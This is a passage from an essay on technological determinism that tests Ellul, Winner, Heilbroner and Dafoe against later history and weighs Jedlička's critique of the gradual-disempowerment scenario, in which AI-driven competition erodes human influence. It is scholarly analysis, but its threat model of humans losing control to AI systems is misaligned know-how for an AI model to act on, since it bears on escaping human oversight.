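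Jedlička's second criticism is that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as lobbying by companies that gain from AI. He wants them to also include feedback that slows the process, such as the public noticing what is happening and turning against it. He points out that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it has taken many.

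Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the extreme case, in which people's reactions to the AI they expect become powerful enough to change the AI that developers build. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it. But Jedlička acknowledges that governments might suppress an upheaval and come out of it stronger, delaying change for decades.

The most serious charge comes from Jedlička, who finds it implausible that societies would slide into disempowerment without major revolts, because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters'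 strike of 2023. He adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations.

Resistance is central to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who say that it has worked because institutions needed people and might stop working once institutions no longer do. Jedlička says that they mention revolt only in passing and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it, but that assumption follows from their main argument. To refute it, he would need to show that people could still win such conflicts once nobody depended on their work, and his examples all come from periods when somebody did. The screenwriters, for example, won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not yet make their programmes without writers.

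The older cases are also mixed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The Swing rioters did better. The courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but many farmers were slow to bring back the threshing machines. Jedlička says that the direct effects of such episodes were often short-lived. These cases are convincing evidence that people will resist, which is all he claims, but much weaker evidence that resistance will change the outcome.

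This disagreement may depend more on timing than on sociology. As people lose influence, they have more reason to resist but less power to do so. Resistance should therefore be most effective partway through this process, when enough people have been hurt to form a large movement but employers and governments still need many of them. Kulveit and colleagues say too little about that period, and Jedlička says too little about what comes after it.

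Jedlička's argument is stronger if disempowerment happens quickly. Dafoe's argument from scale defends claims about the long run, but Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment might take only a few years. The bicycle, by comparison, took nineteen years to reach its final form. Over a few years, one strike, election or court ruling can make a large difference, and constructivist case studies are good evidence of that. If disempowerment takes many decades, Jedlička's examples of contingency become less relevant, though people would also have longer to respond.

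He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly, the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary rules. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. But these differences would protect people only if a country could hold back for long without losing out to its rivals, and Dafoe's own theory of military and economic competition gives reason to doubt that it could.

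Jedlička does not say how likely any of his alternatives are, and he admits that he has not turned them into a procedure for building scenarios. He also grants that events might follow the gradual disempowerment story for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them. His paper is a good reason to be less confident that current trends lead to disempowerment, but not to dismiss the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

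Other STS scholars made a more political argument in 2026. Tudge and Schmitt wrote that determinism benefits the few people who have gained wealth and power from technology, because it makes their choices look inevitable and leads everyone else to believe that their only role is to adapt. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) reports a similar argument by Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling about technology in general. They want to expose the interests behind technological development, take more precautions where its effects are uncertain, and give the public more say in decisions.

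Mumford, who had called the idea of an irresistible machine a myth, would have agreed with nearly all of this. When an AI executive tells the public that mass automation is coming whatever anyone does, he is making a prediction, but he is also discouraging people from trying to stop him.

Tudge and Schmitt go further and say that if technology is socially constructed, "then it can be reconstructed", but this does not follow. English spelling is purely a social construction, yet reformers have tried for centuries to change it with very little success. Exposing powerful interests would not help, because none is keeping the "k" in "knife". Spelling is hard to change because each writer has good reason to spell as everyone else does, even if most would prefer a better system.

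Tudge and Schmitt cite DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, as evidence that developers can depart from the Western approach, because its makers put efficiency and access ahead of scale. DeepSeek does show that there was more than one way to build a powerful model. But it surprised rivals by being more efficient, which makes it an odd counterexample to Ellul, who argued that the pursuit of efficiency drives technology. Its success also gave those rivals another reason to hurry.

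## If people take every decision, what could put technology beyond their control?

The constructivists also objected to the critics of autonomous technology that people, with their own interests and opinions, make the decisions in every laboratory, ministry and boardroom. If these people have nonetheless lost control of technical change, something must be pushing them into choices they would rather not make. Ellul was vague about what that was. He described the symptoms at length, such as technicians who no longer ask what their methods are for, but when he called technique autonomous he was mostly naming the problem, not explaining it.

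Dafoe made a harsher version of this complaint in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that Ellul, Mumford and Winner had all treated an abstraction as if it could act. That is unfair to Winner, who wrote that his argument had nothing to do with "any occult force" and described two ways people could lose control through their own ordinary decisions.

### Side effects and requirements

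Winner used the term technological drift for the build-up of unplanned side effects. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s they replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. A schoolteacher had brought the first one to use on fishing trips, and the herders saw that they could use snowmobiles to round up all their reindeer in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter close to the animals, which went wild. The herds then shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups put a strain on pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines, sold their stock and gave up herding, so a community with few differences of wealth soon had clear winners and losers.

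The Skolts chose the snowmobile but not its consequences. Winner thought much of modern life was like this, and that such cases undermined the usual account of American politics, in which people organise to defend their interests. People cannot organise until they know their interests are at stake. For example, by the time residents learn what a chemical has done to their river, they can do little except ask for compensation.

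He also pointed out that people could have foreseen many of these effects, such as the growing noise of cities. He argued that they seldom tried because they expected new inventions to bring unplanned benefits, which they did not want to risk losing. He called the result "a voluntary determinism".

That makes drift a weaker explanation of lost control. If the problem is that nobody looks ahead, a society can start doing so, as governments did when they required drug companies to test new medicines. Drift also has no direction, so accidental side effects should sometimes give people more control and sometimes less, and send different societies in different directions. They don't explain why nearly all societies have ended up with faster transport and deadlier weapons.

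The snowmobile story contains a better explanation, which Winner did not draw out. Once the reindeer had gone wild, only an organised group of herders on snowmobiles could collect them. A herder who preferred skis could no longer make a living that way, because his neighbours had bought snowmobiles.

Winner's "technological imperative" does give technological change a direction. A machine works only if people provide everything it depends on. Drivers need car factories, mechanics, fuel and roads, and the people who supply these need other things in turn. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution. Textile manufacturers with new machinery needed steam engines, which took coal and iron to build and run. Moving these goods required better transport, so people built railways, which used still more coal and iron. Nobody who bought an early spinning machine was choosing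 to have railways built. Countries that industrialised later often met such requirements in advance, rearranging work and family life for industries they did not yet have.

But the chain starts only if people want the technology. They need petrol, for example, only if they want to drive. Winner compared having a technology to having a child, which commits the parents to years of work that they did not foresee in any detail. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the limit of the argument, because people can decide not to have children. The imperative explains why it is hard to stop halfway, but not why whole societies start, including some whose members dislike the results they have seen elsewhere.

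### A natural order of inventions

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Heilbroner considered whether technology develops in a fixed order. He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner believed that in any society trying to improve production, the steam-mill has to come after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity.

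He offered three pieces of evidence: inventors working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps beyond what came before, and scientists can predict roughly what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

He also gave two reasons for expecting a fixed order. People cannot apply knowledge they do not have, and they cannot build what their industries cannot make. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in the ancient world, but only as a toy. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and nobody could build steam engines in quantity until a machine-tool industry could supply the parts.

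Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a recent example. Researchers had long known how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. But the method could not achieve much until computing was cheap enough, so the breakthrough could not have come much earlier. Once computing was very cheap, any doctoral student could try the method, so the breakthrough was unlikely to come much later.

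Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he warned that it is easy to look back at a sequence of events and mistake it for a necessary one. Some of his evidence also points the other way. He cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways of controlling birth, and takes these clusters as a sign that inventions do not arrive at random. That may be so, but having 21 ways to fly also gives people a choice. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, concludes that there are more workable paths than most people assume, though it considers whether such cases are relevant to the modern era.

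Even if Heilbroner was right that technologies develop in a fixed order, that would not explain the loss of control, because a fixed order does not force anyone to take the next step. Potters in ancient Mexico put wheels on toy animals, but nobody there went on to build carts. Heilbroner accepted that people affect where technology advances. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, where governments and customers took little interest, but succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

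He came closer to an explanation at the end of his article, where he argued that technology took on an "automatic" character under capitalism. Markets largely determined which inventions people pursued and how far they spread, and governments committed to laissez-faire did little to soften the effects. Mill owners adopted the power loom to keep up with one another, and hand-weavers were ruined without anyone having decided to ruin them.

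This is half of the theory that Dafoe later proposed. Heilbroner thought the problem was specific to a period when technical change had sped up but the means of controlling it were "still rudimentary". He said it would last until the public had far more control over technology. But he set aside the technology of war, so he did not consider what happens to a society that has that control and uses it to refuse a technology.

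### Sunk costs

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that large systems gain "technological momentum". Once people have put money, training and careers into a system, they have strong reasons to keep it going. Americans built spread-out cities around the car, for example, and now find it hard to create dense, walkable centres.

Technological momentum does help keep existing systems in place. A town with a gasworks, gas fitters and gas lamps has good reason to ignore electricity. Sunk costs therefore cannot explain the pattern the critics complained about, in which people keep replacing systems that work. Dafoe also suspects that scholars exaggerate the importance of early investments, since the winning technology would often have won anyway on its costs and benefits.

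### Competition between groups

Opponents of determinism often said that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through". He had named this theory military-economic adaptationism in his 2015 article on determinism.

According to this argument, any group is free to ignore a new technology when it appears. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, that group can undersell its neighbours, buy their land or conquer them. The neighbours can then adopt the technology too, or gradually lose the resources their way of life depends on. Eventually most of the surviving groups use it, whether or not anybody wanted the resulting world.

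Dafoe describes the pressures as layers. What people first build depends on their tastes and ideas, but if they want it to spread, they must compete with others for resources. A society that prospers must also survive its neighbours' armies. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed the environment above all of these layers, because a society that beats its rivals may still ruin its own land.

The outer layers matter less often, but they limit what people can sustain. The theory can therefore accommodate the constructivists' case studies. Cyclists in the 1880s could argue freely about the size of a wheel because their decision would not bankrupt any company outside the bicycle trade or bring down a country.

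This selection can work without societies collapsing one by one. Aircraft designers can find out whether a wing is any good by testing it in a wind tunnel instead of crashing an aeroplane. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war and reform its army beforehand. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", and it explains how competition could affect people even during a long peace.

It also makes the theory harder to test, as Dafoe acknowledges. A king who builds railways may fear his neighbours or may simply believe in national greatness, and his speeches will sound much the same either way. The theory also becomes circular, and can never be wrong, if a "useful" technology means whatever the survivors adopted. To avoid this, a historian would need to measure the advantage separately, perhaps by crop yields or the range of a gun, and then check whether groups with it gained at the expense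 of groups without it.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether Britain, an island with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really plans its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a great deal, but thought appeals to national security could still push governments into reform.

Dafoe's British example was electricity. Hughes had argued that small local power systems suited British ideas of democracy. Dafoe says these systems lasted until the Second World War, when they had become too expensive and the country adopted more of a national grid. The dates don't quite fit, because Parliament created the board that built the grid in 1926, and engineers had largely finished it several years before the war. The pressure to change therefore looks more economic than military.

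### Japan and the gun

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. In his account, the government gave up firearms by gathering the gunsmiths in one place and paying them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. This lasted about two hundred years. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He later returned with more ships, as he had promised. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

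If this is right, a society refused an efficient weapon but could do so only until a stronger power arrived. The account of the guns is wrong, but the account of Perry is broadly accurate, except that Dafoe describes Perry's wooden-hulled steamers as made of metal.

The idea that Japan gave up the gun comes from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have dismissed the idea for lack of evidence. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

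Villagers mostly used their guns against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that people saw guns as farm tools for much of the period, and came to see them clearly as weapons only in the 1840s, when they were anxious about masterless samurai and other disorderly people.

The shoguns tightly restricted gun-making and paid gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns. But the gunsmiths kept supplying the government, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. Production fell because the civil wars had ended and the shoguns did not want regional lords to arm themselves. Japan therefore kept its guns but did little to improve them.

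Without a refusal, the case cannot show what happens to societies that refuse, but it may still support Dafoe's theory. The shoguns had beaten their rivals at home, and the sea protected them from rivals abroad, so they had little reason to spend money on better guns, as the theory would lead us to expect. When the competition returned, Japan changed fast. Even before Perry arrived, the lord of Saga, whose men helped to guard the port of Nagasaki, had built a Western-style furnace for casting iron cannon.

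Still, this is one case, and Dafoe chose it because it seemed to fit. A proper test would also count societies that fell behind but that nobody attacked.

### An illustration in numbers

An invented example shows how a modest advantage can add up. Two groups each start with 100 units of wealth. One adopts a new technology and its wealth grows by 3 percent a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 1 percent. After ten years the adopters hold 55 percent of the total, a lead the refusers might hardly notice. After a century the adopters have about 1,922 units and the refusers about 270, which gives the adopters about 88 percent of the total.

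The refusers are not poor, however. They have 2.7 times what they started with, and growing more slowly does not by itself force them to change. They come under pressure only if both groups want the same things, such as land, or if the adopters decide to use their strength against them. Faster growth gives a group the means to coerce others but not the motive, and Dafoe's theory requires both. In Japan, the motive came from Perry's government.

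Suppose the two groups make a binding agreement at the start that removes the two-point advantage, perhaps by giving up the technology together. Both then grow by 1 percent a year, and each keeps half of the total for as long as the agreement lasts. If they wait fifty years before signing, the adopters already hold 73 percent, and equal growth preserves that lead. The agreement also has to be binding, because otherwise each group would gain by secretly using the technology and would suspect the other of doing so.

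### When competition leaves people little choice

The example suggests that people lose control of technology only when competition is strong enough that those who fall behind lose something they need. Wiblin observed that the shoguns could never have fallen so far behind on the steppes of Asia, where they would have constantly feared invasion.

The size of the advantage matters too. If the technology in the example had added only 0.2 percentage points of growth, the adopters would hold 55 percent after a century, and the refusers could carry on for generations. Finally, people escape the pressure if they can make rules that bind all competitors, as cycling's governing body did when it banned recumbents.

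AI could affect all of these conditions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that competition during a period of explosive growth may encourage people to hand over society's functions to AI systems bit by bit, even if this erodes important values. Such growth would also compress the century in the example into a much shorter time.

On the other hand, the paper suggests that AI diplomats could broker agreements that rivals cannot reach today. Two countries could let their AI delegates discuss military secrets, report only the terms of a deal and forget everything else. This might let the countries find an agreement, but they would still have to enforce it, which was the harder problem in the numerical example.

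Competition can also benefit people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that peaceful competition has been a major force for progress, because it lowers prices and favours better ideas. Dafoe's theory implies only that whatever helps a group compete will spread, whether or not it is good for the group's members.

Farming is his example of a change that probably did not make most people better off. The evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell between the adoption of agriculture and the industrial revolution, while inequality and warfare grew. One likely reason farming still spread is that a given area of land can feed many more farmers than hunters, so farmers could outnumber hunters even though hunters lived better.

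Morgan MacInnes and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). "Anarchy" here means the absence of a world government, which leaves states to look after their own security. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarises their framework as a competitive filter that limits which kinds of institution can last and steers technological change towards whatever helps states compete.

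A filter of this kind could work against democracy. Democracies may have lasted partly because free and educated citizens made their countries rich and strong, and AI could give the advantage to a different kind of state. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a government that relied on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Democracy could become harder to defend even if voters valued it as much as ever.

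The history of government looks less orderly than this. *Historical Government* (Heldring, 2025) finds that early governments were diverse and that their later development involved innovation and frequent collapse rather than an "evolutionary" path. The collapses are compatible with a competitive filter, which works by eliminating some kinds of state. The diversity is harder to reconcile with the theory, because if very different governments lasted for a long time side by side, the filter was weak and rulers had more freedom than the theory suggests.

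### Does competition rescue Ellul's theory or replace it?

Dafoe keeps Ellul's central observation that people can take every decision and still not control the result. Ellul thinks they lose control because they have come to judge everything by efficiency. Dafoe attributes the loss to competition instead, since people may judge by any standard they like, but those who neglect wealth and military power eventually lose out to those who don't.

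Ellul expected efficient methods to replace less efficient ones everywhere, even in sport and amusement. Dafoe's theory gives a reason to expect this only where the efficient methods make a group richer or stronger than its rivals, so a country could keep its inefficient spelling and slow bicycle races indefinitely. The theories also disagree about remedies. Ellul would have regarded a treaty to restrain a technology as one more technique, but on Dafoe's theory a treaty that bound every competitor would remove the pressure to adopt it. The ban on recumbents supports Dafoe on both points.

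Competition is therefore more a replacement for Ellul's theory than a defense of it. The term "autonomous technology" is also misleading here, since the pressure comes from other people. A world government with no rivals could stop developing its technology, much as Japan's shoguns did with their matchlocks.

Dafoe's theory leaves out how people's wants change after they adopt a technology under pressure. Many of the samurai who first studied Western gunnery did so to keep the West out. Their grandchildren grew up in a country proud of its shipyards and steelworks, and few of them would have signed a treaty to give these up. A binding agreement can protect a way of life only while some people still want it back, and Ellul and Winner said more than Dafoe about why such people become scarce.

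## Which of the critics' predictions did later history refute?

Ellul finished *La Technique* more than seventy years ago, and Mumford and Galbraith wrote in the 1960s, so much of what they expected should have happened by now if they were right. Some of their predictions were specific enough to check against dates and figures, but others were too vague for any event to contradict.

| Prediction | Made by | Verdict |
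|---|---|---|
| A few organisations dominate each technical field | Ellul, Mumford | Partly right |
| The state ends up controlling all of them | Ellul | Refuted in the West |
| Planning replaces markets, and East and West converge | Galbraith, Ellul | Refuted |
| Whatever can be built will be built | Ellul | Refuted |
| Politicians cannot regulate technical systems | Ellul | Refuted |
| Politicians cannot refuse crucial systems the growth they need | Winner | Partly right |
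| Democracy retreats as technique advances | Ellul | Refuted as a steady trend |
| People lose their inner freedom without noticing | Ellul | Untestable |

### Control from a single centre

Ellul's argument for centralisation began with engineers, who want to join up separate electricity networks because these cost more to run and need awkward routes for their lines. Once every field has its own centre, somebody has to coordinate the centres, and Ellul thought only the state could. *Technique and Control* explains that he expected an impersonal regulator of the economy, which need not resemble Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. Mumford warned in 1964 that unless people changed course, "every residual autonomy will be wiped out", or would survive only as a toy, like elections for leaders already chosen.

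Winner took most of his premises from these writers but disagreed with them about centralisation. He found that they used the word for three different things: a few organisations come to dominate a field, each organisation is run from its own centre, and the state eventually controls them all. Social scientists had already gathered a good deal of evidence against the second and third claims. Branch offices, for instance, use what they know to pursue their own aims and frustrate headquarters.

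Some of these social scientists concluded that complex organisations would have to spread information and power so widely that democracy was inevitable. Winner thought this was wishful, and joked that during the French Revolution they would have invented "the self-storming Bastille". Most large organisations were still trying to run themselves from the top, and often succeeding.

Winner himself objected to the last step, from a few big systems to one. By the time the electricity, oil and aerospace industries are large enough for a state to want to merge them into a single plan, each also has the money, information and political allies to refuse. A government does not gain control of a power company by giving it subsidies and rights of way. Winner therefore expected power to be spread among the big systems, whose managers would press their requirements on the state.

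This led Winner to redefine technocracy so that a country could be one even if no technicians held office. Researchers had looked for a ruling group of experts, with mixed results. Winner thought it hardly mattered whether such a group existed, because a senator or a voter with no technical training can see that a city needs electricity and that an aircraft factory provides jobs.

Winner's prediction has held up better than Ellul's. Ellul could not imagine a state leaving radio and television in private hands without at least strong regulation, because private citizens would use them to agitate against the state. France ended its state broadcasting monopoly in 1982 and sold its main television channel, TF1, in 1987. That year, American regulators dropped the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial issues. *Technique and Control* concedes that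 Ellul was wrong about private media empires but argues that their owners did use them to agitate against the state, as he expected.

Computers also developed in a way Mumford had not expected. Seven years after he described a "Central Computer" taking the king's place, Apple began selling the Apple II to households, and by 2000 about half of American homes had a computer. The internet let people connect their own networks and publish what they liked without a central authority's permission. For perhaps twenty years, it was reasonable to think that computing had refuted the predictions of all three kinds of centralisation.

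The first kind of prediction has since become more plausible again. In August 2024 an American judge found that Google, which handled about 90 percent of the country's web searches, had illegally maintained a monopoly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together supply roughly 60 percent of the world's rented cloud computing, and many of the companies that train the most capable AI models either belong to this group or buy computing power from it. Ellul argued that firms grow because only large ones can afford the latest equipment. That explains AI companies well but Google's search business less well, because Google also paid phone makers and browser companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default.

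Whether these companies answer to the state depends on the country. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Winner expected this kind of dependence. In November 2020, the Chinese government stopped the payments company Ant Group from completing the largest share sale in history two days before it was due, which is closer to what Ellul expected. But the Chinese Communist Party won power in a civil war, long before there were payment apps to coordinate, so even this case gives Ellul's explanation little support.

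### Planning and convergence

Galbraith thought large Western firms had to plan, much as Soviet ministries did, and inferred that the two economies were becoming more alike. Ellul had gone further, writing in a passage quoted in *Technique and Control* that "the facts direct us toward the planned economy", whatever anyone thought of it in theory. He considered only two systems truly suited to a technical economy: full planning, and corporatism, in which the state organises industry through official bodies of employers and workers. He expected competition to survive, but in such a minor role that liberal capitalism would be a sham.

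The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Its planners had done badly at much of what Ellul thought planning did best. In the late 1960s the government gave up on its own competing mainframe lines and had its engineers copy IBM's System/360. In East Germany, customers waited ten years or more for a Trabant, a small car with a two-stroke engine that had hardly changed since the early 1960s. China's leaders began moving towards markets in 1978, and its economy grew much faster afterwards. Communist and capitalist economies did converge somewhat, but mainly because the communist countries gave up central planning.

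Ellul also thought dictatorships could exploit technique more fully than democracies, which have to debate and justify every step. *Technique and Control* replies that a dictator's subordinates hesitate to bring him bad news and that nobody can check his mistakes. The Soviet record supports this. Debate is slow, but it is also one way engineers and officials find out that something doesn't work.

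Meanwhile, Western governments were removing controls. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and much of trucking and the railways in 1980. The telephone monopoly AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984 to settle an antitrust case. Airlines are a difficult case for Galbraith's argument because they need expensive equipment, long-range planning and close coordination. Pan Am and Eastern, two of the most famous American carriers, closed in 1991, and other airlines took over their passengers.

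Galbraith was impressed that none of the hundred largest American industrial corporations lost money in 1957, a recession year. The companies he used as examples did less well later. General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, General Electric finished splitting into three companies in 2024, and Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025. General Motors' many planners could not stop Americans from buying Toyotas. Winner should have checked whether firms controlled their markets instead of treating the idea as too familiar to need it.

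Ellul's defenders could point out that the state was involved in two of these three endings. The American government put about $50 billion into General Motors and for a time owned most of it. It approved the sale of U.S. Steel only after obtaining a "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. *Technique and Control* adds the stagflation of the 1970s, the recession of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic as occasions when American governments had to plan, and claims a clear upward trend in such planning.

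Ellul was right that governments would go on managing their economies, but wrong to think that this would turn into central planning. Governments do more than they used to. Public spending in rich countries rose from under 30 percent of gross domestic product in 1960 to over 40 percent by 1980, and it has mostly stayed there. But a list of crises leaves out the deregulation between them, and rescuing a car company is very different from deciding how many cars it should make.

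### Technologies that people gave up

Ellul quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary. Ellul called this a master phrase for all technical evolution. This is his most testable claim, because even one important technology that people could have built but didn't would count against it.

Building nuclear weapons turned out not to be necessary for most of the countries that could have done so. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them, although several dozen probably have the technical ability to build them. Sweden ran a weapons programme and gave it up. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990.

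Congress had every reason Winner had described to keep funding the American supersonic airliner. Boeing was already building prototypes, and Seattle depended on Boeing. In March 1971 both houses voted to end the funding anyway, after a campaign about noise, cost and damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France built Concorde, but only their own national airlines bought it, and the last one retired in 2003.

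The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025. It hopes to build an airliner and may succeed. A believer in Soustelle's phrase might therefore say that Congress only postponed the technology, but if the claim allows for a delay of fifty years, it is hard to think of anything that would refute it.

The growth of nuclear power slowed after many reactors had already been built. In the early 1970s American officials expected the country to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, but it had just over a hundred. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, although they could have run for years longer. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17 percent in the 1990s and has fallen to about 9 percent.

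Much of this was due to rising costs and slower growth in demand, and some economists would say that the market rejected an inefficient technology. Ellul can't use that defence, because in his account of automation the economic reasons only followed the technical possibility. If high costs can stop a technology that engineers know how to build, economic reasons matter more than he allowed.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are harder still for him to explain, because they had already passed the test of efficiency. They were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later joined it. Countries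 have since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a manufacturer had little to gain by moving to one. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had dropped back within about two years.

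Defenders of Ellul can fairly reply that manufacturers gave up one technique only by adopting another. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to restrict those too. This illustrates well what Ellul called self-augmentation, in which each technical solution creates problems for the next one to solve. But Soustelle's phrase was about whether people can refuse to make something that works, and in this case they did.

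In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed other technologies that people have held back from despite their benefits. They include human cloning, geoengineering, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators stopped human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Some of this restraint was probably a mistake, but even a mistaken refusal refutes the prediction. The list does not show how common refusal is, because Grace looked for examples of it and did not count the technologies that people worried about and then adopted.

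Restraint is weakest when weapons can be developed in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then violated it with an enormous secret programme. Its leaders feared a rival, and inspectors had no right to enter its laboratories. Military competition can therefore lead a state to break a treaty that has no means of verification, but this is a much narrower claim than Ellul's.

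### Clean air

Ellul doubted that politicians could direct technical systems at all. He thought the expert presents one reasonable solution, and the politician can accept it or try something unreasonable at his own peril. According to *Technique and Control*, he believed that elected representatives who intervene for their constituents only disturb the administrators' work. He expected parliaments to give way because they were too slow.

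The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a counterexample to Winner's reverse adaptation, under which legislators would have adjusted their goals to the available equipment. Congress ordered car makers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent within five or six years, although no manufacturer had equipment that could do it. The companies said it was impossible and won several delays, but they fitted catalytic converters to most new cars from the 1975 model year and later met standards stricter than the original ones.

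According to the Environmental Protection Agency, combined emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy nearly quadrupled. Lead, which oil companies had added to petrol since the 1920s, is the most striking case. The average young American child had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s, and now has less than one.

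These figures alone don't prove that the law worked, because factories might have become cleaner anyway or moved abroad. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker compared these explanations in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018). They found that air pollution from American factories fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2008, even though output grew, and that environmental regulation accounted for most of the fall. Trade and higher productivity mattered much less.

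Some cases count against this. While Winner was writing, it came out that the aircraft company Lockheed had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands. He observed that anyone listening to the earlier government debates would have thought the purchases were a free public choice. More recently, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them.

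The Clean Air Act exempted existing power stations from its strictest standards because Congress assumed they would soon close, which gave utilities a reason to keep the dirtiest ones running for decades. Regulatory capture and evasion are common enough that nobody should assume a regulator will do its job. Still, pollution fell by 78 percent despite a few scandals, and American regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests.

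Winner's claim was narrower than Ellul's and has held up better. He thought a society could not refuse to support the growth of systems it depended on, because the alternative might be bad service, poverty or chaos. For example, Americans drove about 1.1 trillion miles in 1970 and about 3.3 trillion in 2019. By then, Congress had made cars much cleaner but had done little to reduce the need for them.

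Carbon dioxide is a better test, since a filter on the exhaust will not remove it and the main remedy is to burn less fuel. Worldwide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2023, while governments signed several climate treaties. Winner asked how far society would go in its quest for fuel, and answered "very far indeed". But the European Union cut its emissions by more than a third over roughly the same period while its economy grew. Some politicians have managed to reduce the use of a crucial system, though this is evidently much harder for them than cleaning it up.

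### Longer lives and freer countries

Most people live much longer than their grandparents did, and many spend less of that time at work. Global life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 in 2023. The average West German worker worked roughly 2,400 hours in 1950, and German workers now average fewer than 1,400 hours a year. American hours fell less and have hardly changed since 1980.

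The critics mostly didn't predict that modern technology would make people sicker and busier, which is the view these figures refute. Mumford listed medical care and food among the real goods that the system provides. He feared that it might "poison us wholesale" or exterminate people in the name of security before they could enjoy those goods, but so far it has not. Ellul would have asked how people spend the extra hours, because he thought that even rest and amusement had become techniques for fitting people to their work. In his view, someone who spends a free evening watching television is no freer than before. Surveys of working hours can't test that claim, and neither can surveys of happiness, because Ellul expected well-adjusted people to be content.

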